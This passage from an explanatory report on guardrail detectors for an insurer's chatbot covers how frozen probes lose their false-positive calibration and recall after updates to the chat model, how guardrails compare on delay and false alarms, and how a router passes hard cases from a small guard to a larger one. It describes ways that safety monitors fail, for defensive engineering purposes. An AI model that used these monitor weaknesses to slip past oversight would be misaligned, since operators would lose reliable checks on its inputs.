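Every score moves by w·d, so the ranking and the AUC stay the same, but the threshold stays fixed. Suppose the scores of acceptable messages are normally distributed and the insurer sets its threshold to flag 1% of these messages. If an update raises all the scores by one standard deviation, the probe will flag about 9% of them.

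Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this effect with probes that detect harmful prompts. They trained probes on Mistral 7B, set each threshold for a false-positive rate of 1%, and then fine-tuned the model with LoRA on three datasets, leaving the probes and thresholds unchanged. Alpaca contains general instructions, while PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-harmless are for safety training. The table shows the factor by which the false-positive rate missed its target, averaged across the model's layers on a logarithmic scale, and the highest false-positive rate in any layer.

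| Training data | Training steps | Typical miss | Highest false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 25 | 1.6 times | 1.6% |
| Alpaca | 100 | 1.4 times | 1.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 25 | 10 times | 21% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 100 | 4.6 times | 10% |
| HH-harmless | 25 | 14 times | 34% |
| HH-harmless | 100 | 6.7 times | 12% |

Safety training reduced the probe's accuracy much more than general training did, even after only 25 steps. With all three datasets, the error was largest at that point. Shire and Kim suggest that safety training moves the hidden states of harmless prompts towards the probe's harmful side. HH-harmless overlaps with the test prompts, so PKU-SafeRLHF provides the cleaner comparison. Each result comes from a single training run. The study has no topic labels, but an insurer that trained its chat model to refuse off-topic messages might see a similar shift in a topic probe.

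Shire and Kim also tested 16 public model updates, two of them on a second dataset, for a total of 18 comparisons. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten comparisons, fell by more than half in one, and changed by smaller amounts in the other seven. The largest increase, from 1.0% to 15.1%, would raise the insurer's weekly false alarms from about 100 to 1,480. The AUC never changed by more than 0.006, so an operator that checked only the AUC would have missed these increases.

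Eight of the ten large increases came from a group made up mostly of updates from a base model to a chat model, which an operator is unlikely to make to a live chatbot. But updates from one chat model to the next also caused problems. The false-positive rate more than doubled between Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, although the default system prompt also changed. Between two versions of Mistral's chat model, the probe's recall fell from 74% to 37%.

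To repair a detector after a model update, the operator runs about 1,000 stored acceptable messages through the updated model and chooses a new threshold from their scores. In the nine comparisons where Shire and Kim report this repair, it brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.98% and 1.02%. It doesn't necessarily restore recall. After the update with the largest increase in false positives, recall was 35% with the new threshold, compared with 40% before the update.

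The stored messages have to be acceptable. When high-scoring harmful prompts made up 1% of the set, the new threshold was so high that the probe caught less than 2% of harmful prompts. An insurer that used an unlabeled random sample of its traffic could have a similar problem. About 20 of every 1,000 messages would be off-topic, so a threshold that flags only ten of the 1,000 could catch at most half of the off-topic ones.

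A separate classifier avoids this failure because it processes the text with its own weights, so a customer's message gets the same score before and after an update to the chat model. The same is true of a probe on a second model that the insurer never updates. Other changes could still affect either detector. A new chat model may write in a different style, which could affect a classifier that checks replies, and a company that rents out a guard model may update it.

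Updates to the chat model can affect a guardrail adapter too, but Shire and Kim didn't test adapters, so the size of the effect is unknown. kNNGuard would need new hidden states for its stored examples, which take seconds to compute. An insurer that relies on the chat model's own refusals has no threshold to reset, so it would have to test the refusals again after every update and perhaps rewrite the system prompt.

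### Delay and false alarms

Kumar and colleagues also measured how long each guardrail takes and how often it flags harmless prompts. The table shows some of the results. "Everyday prompts" are ordinary requests from NoRobots, and "harmful-looking prompts" are harmless ones from PHTest. The false-positive rates are calculated from the published F1 scores, assuming that neither set contains anything harmful. Under that assumption, a guardrail that passes a share s of a set has an F1 of 2s / (1 + s).

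| Guardrail | Everyday prompts flagged | Harmful-looking prompts flagged | F1 on WildJailbreak | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Content Safety | 0% | 0% | 0.162 | 0.07 |
| Enkrypt AI's service | 3.5% | 15% | 0.843 | 0.05 |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 4.3% | 12% | 0.785 | 0.20 |
| Vijil's small classifier | 8.1% | 27% | 0.887 | 0.08 |
| Llama Guard | 1.0% | 6% | 0.636 | 1.54 |
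| GPT-4o, simple prompt | 0.2% | 5% | 0.819 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o, with reasoning | 0.2% | 8% | 0.897 | 4.30 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, simple prompt | 0.6% | 23% | 0.906 | 2.16 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with reasoning | 0.8% | 25% | 0.895 | 7.88 |

Azure had no false alarms, but it missed most of the attacks. The small classifier and the hosted services were much faster than the general models, but all of them except Azure flagged more everyday prompts. At a false-alarm rate of 3.5%, the insurer would wrongly flag about 340 acceptable messages a week, compared with about 20 at 0.2%.

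Kumar and colleagues conclude that no guardrail is best at safety, usability and speed together. But a slower guardrail isn't always more accurate. Reasoning made Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost six seconds slower and slightly worsened all three accuracy results. The models and services tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the trade-offs may be different now.

A more recent comparison, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, covers 7,232 prompts with harm labels. Artificial Analysis ran the tests in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes several of the guard models, but says it did the analysis independently. It timed the models on similar NVIDIA processors, except for OpenAI's moderation service, which it could reach only over the internet. It sent one prompt at a time, so the results don't show how long customers would wait when many write at once.

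Artificial Analysis also found no single best guard. Some caught more harmful prompts but blocked more harmless ones. It recommends favouring recall where a miss could be dangerous, as in a clinical tool, and a low false-positive rate in ordinary consumer chat. For most of the insurer's topic rules, a low false-positive rate matters more, because an occasional off-topic answer, such as a soup recipe, does little harm. The guards that accept a written policy all received a broad policy about harm, so the comparison doesn't show how well they would apply the insurer's rules.

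The insurer can shorten the customer's wait by checking a message while the chat model starts its reply. If the guard takes 1 second and the chat model takes 0.8 seconds to produce its first word, the customer waits 1.8 seconds when the two run in sequence but 1 second when they run together. The insurer pays for the start of replies it discards, but only for the few messages it flags. The delay from checking replies is harder to reduce, because the system may have to hold back text until the guard has checked it.

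NVIDIA measured the delay guardrails add in a system that includes topic control. The first guardrail added about half a second, and further ones added little. Running all of them reduced the system's output from 112.9 to 98.7 tokens per second, or by 13%.

### Passing hard cases to a stronger detector

In the Anthropic and Gemini studies, a probe that needs little compute passed suspicious or uncertain messages to a stronger detector. The stronger detector doesn't always do better on these messages. In *SafeRoute*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a router to predict when it will.

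The researchers used two versions of Llama Guard 3, with one billion and eight billion parameters. They labeled a training example 1 if the small guard was wrong and the large guard was right, and 0 otherwise. Few examples were labeled 1, so they added paraphrases. The router is a small network that reads the small guard's final hidden state, so it adds little computation.

The table shows F1 scores on five tests with harm labels. The times are relative to running only the small guard.

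| Test set | Small guard F1 | Large guard F1 | SafeRoute F1 | Large guard time | SafeRoute time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 0.664 | 0.705 | 0.734 | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| ToxicChat | 0.341 | 0.487 | 0.483 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| OpenAI's dataset | 0.679 | 0.787 | 0.750 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| XSTest | 0.853 | 0.904 | 0.897 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| HarmBench | 0.785 | 0.846 | 0.843 | 4.7 | 1.8 |

On four of the five sets, SafeRoute came close to or beat the large guard's F1 in less than half the time. It could beat the large guard on WildGuardMix because the small guard is sometimes right when the large one is wrong. A perfect router would have reached an F1 of 0.81 there while using the large guard's verdict for only 5% of the examples.

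The gain on ToxicChat came mainly from fewer false alarms. The published precision and recall imply that the small guard flagged about 14% of harmless messages, the large guard 4% and SafeRoute 6%.

SafeRoute did less well on OpenAI's dataset. A simpler rule, which passes on every message that the small guard gives a probability of harm between about 11% and 89%, had a higher F1 there (0.763) but took longer. Lee and colleagues trained the router on WildGuardMix and warn that its performance depends heavily on the training data. An insurer would need to train a router on its own messages or use the simpler rule.

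If the first detector uses c₁ units of compute per message and the stronger one uses c₂, using both takes less compute than using only the stronger one whenever the share of messages passed to the stronger one is below 1 − c₁/c₂.

Suppose the insurer's small classifier takes 0.03 seconds per message and its guard model takes 1 second. The insurer sets the classifier's threshold low, so it sends the guard model 99% of off-topic messages and 5% of acceptable ones. In a week of 10,000 messages, the guard model receives 688, of which 198 are off-topic and 490 are acceptable. The checks take 10,000 × 0.03 + 688 × 1 = 988 seconds, compared with 10,000 seconds if the guard model checks every message. About 93% of messages wait only 0.03 seconds.

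The effect on accuracy depends on whether the two detectors make the same mistakes. Suppose the guard catches 95% of off-topic messages and would wrongly flag 196 acceptable ones if it read all the traffic. When it reads only what the classifier passes on, it catches about 188 of the 198 off-topic messages it receives. Precision stays at 49% if all 196 false alarms are among the 490 acceptable messages passed on, but rises to 66% if only half of them are.

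These figures assume a very good classifier. In tests on real off-topic messages, small classifiers missed far more than 1%, and the missed messages would never reach the guard. The insurer can lower the classifier's threshold to catch more, but it then has to pay for more checks by the guard.
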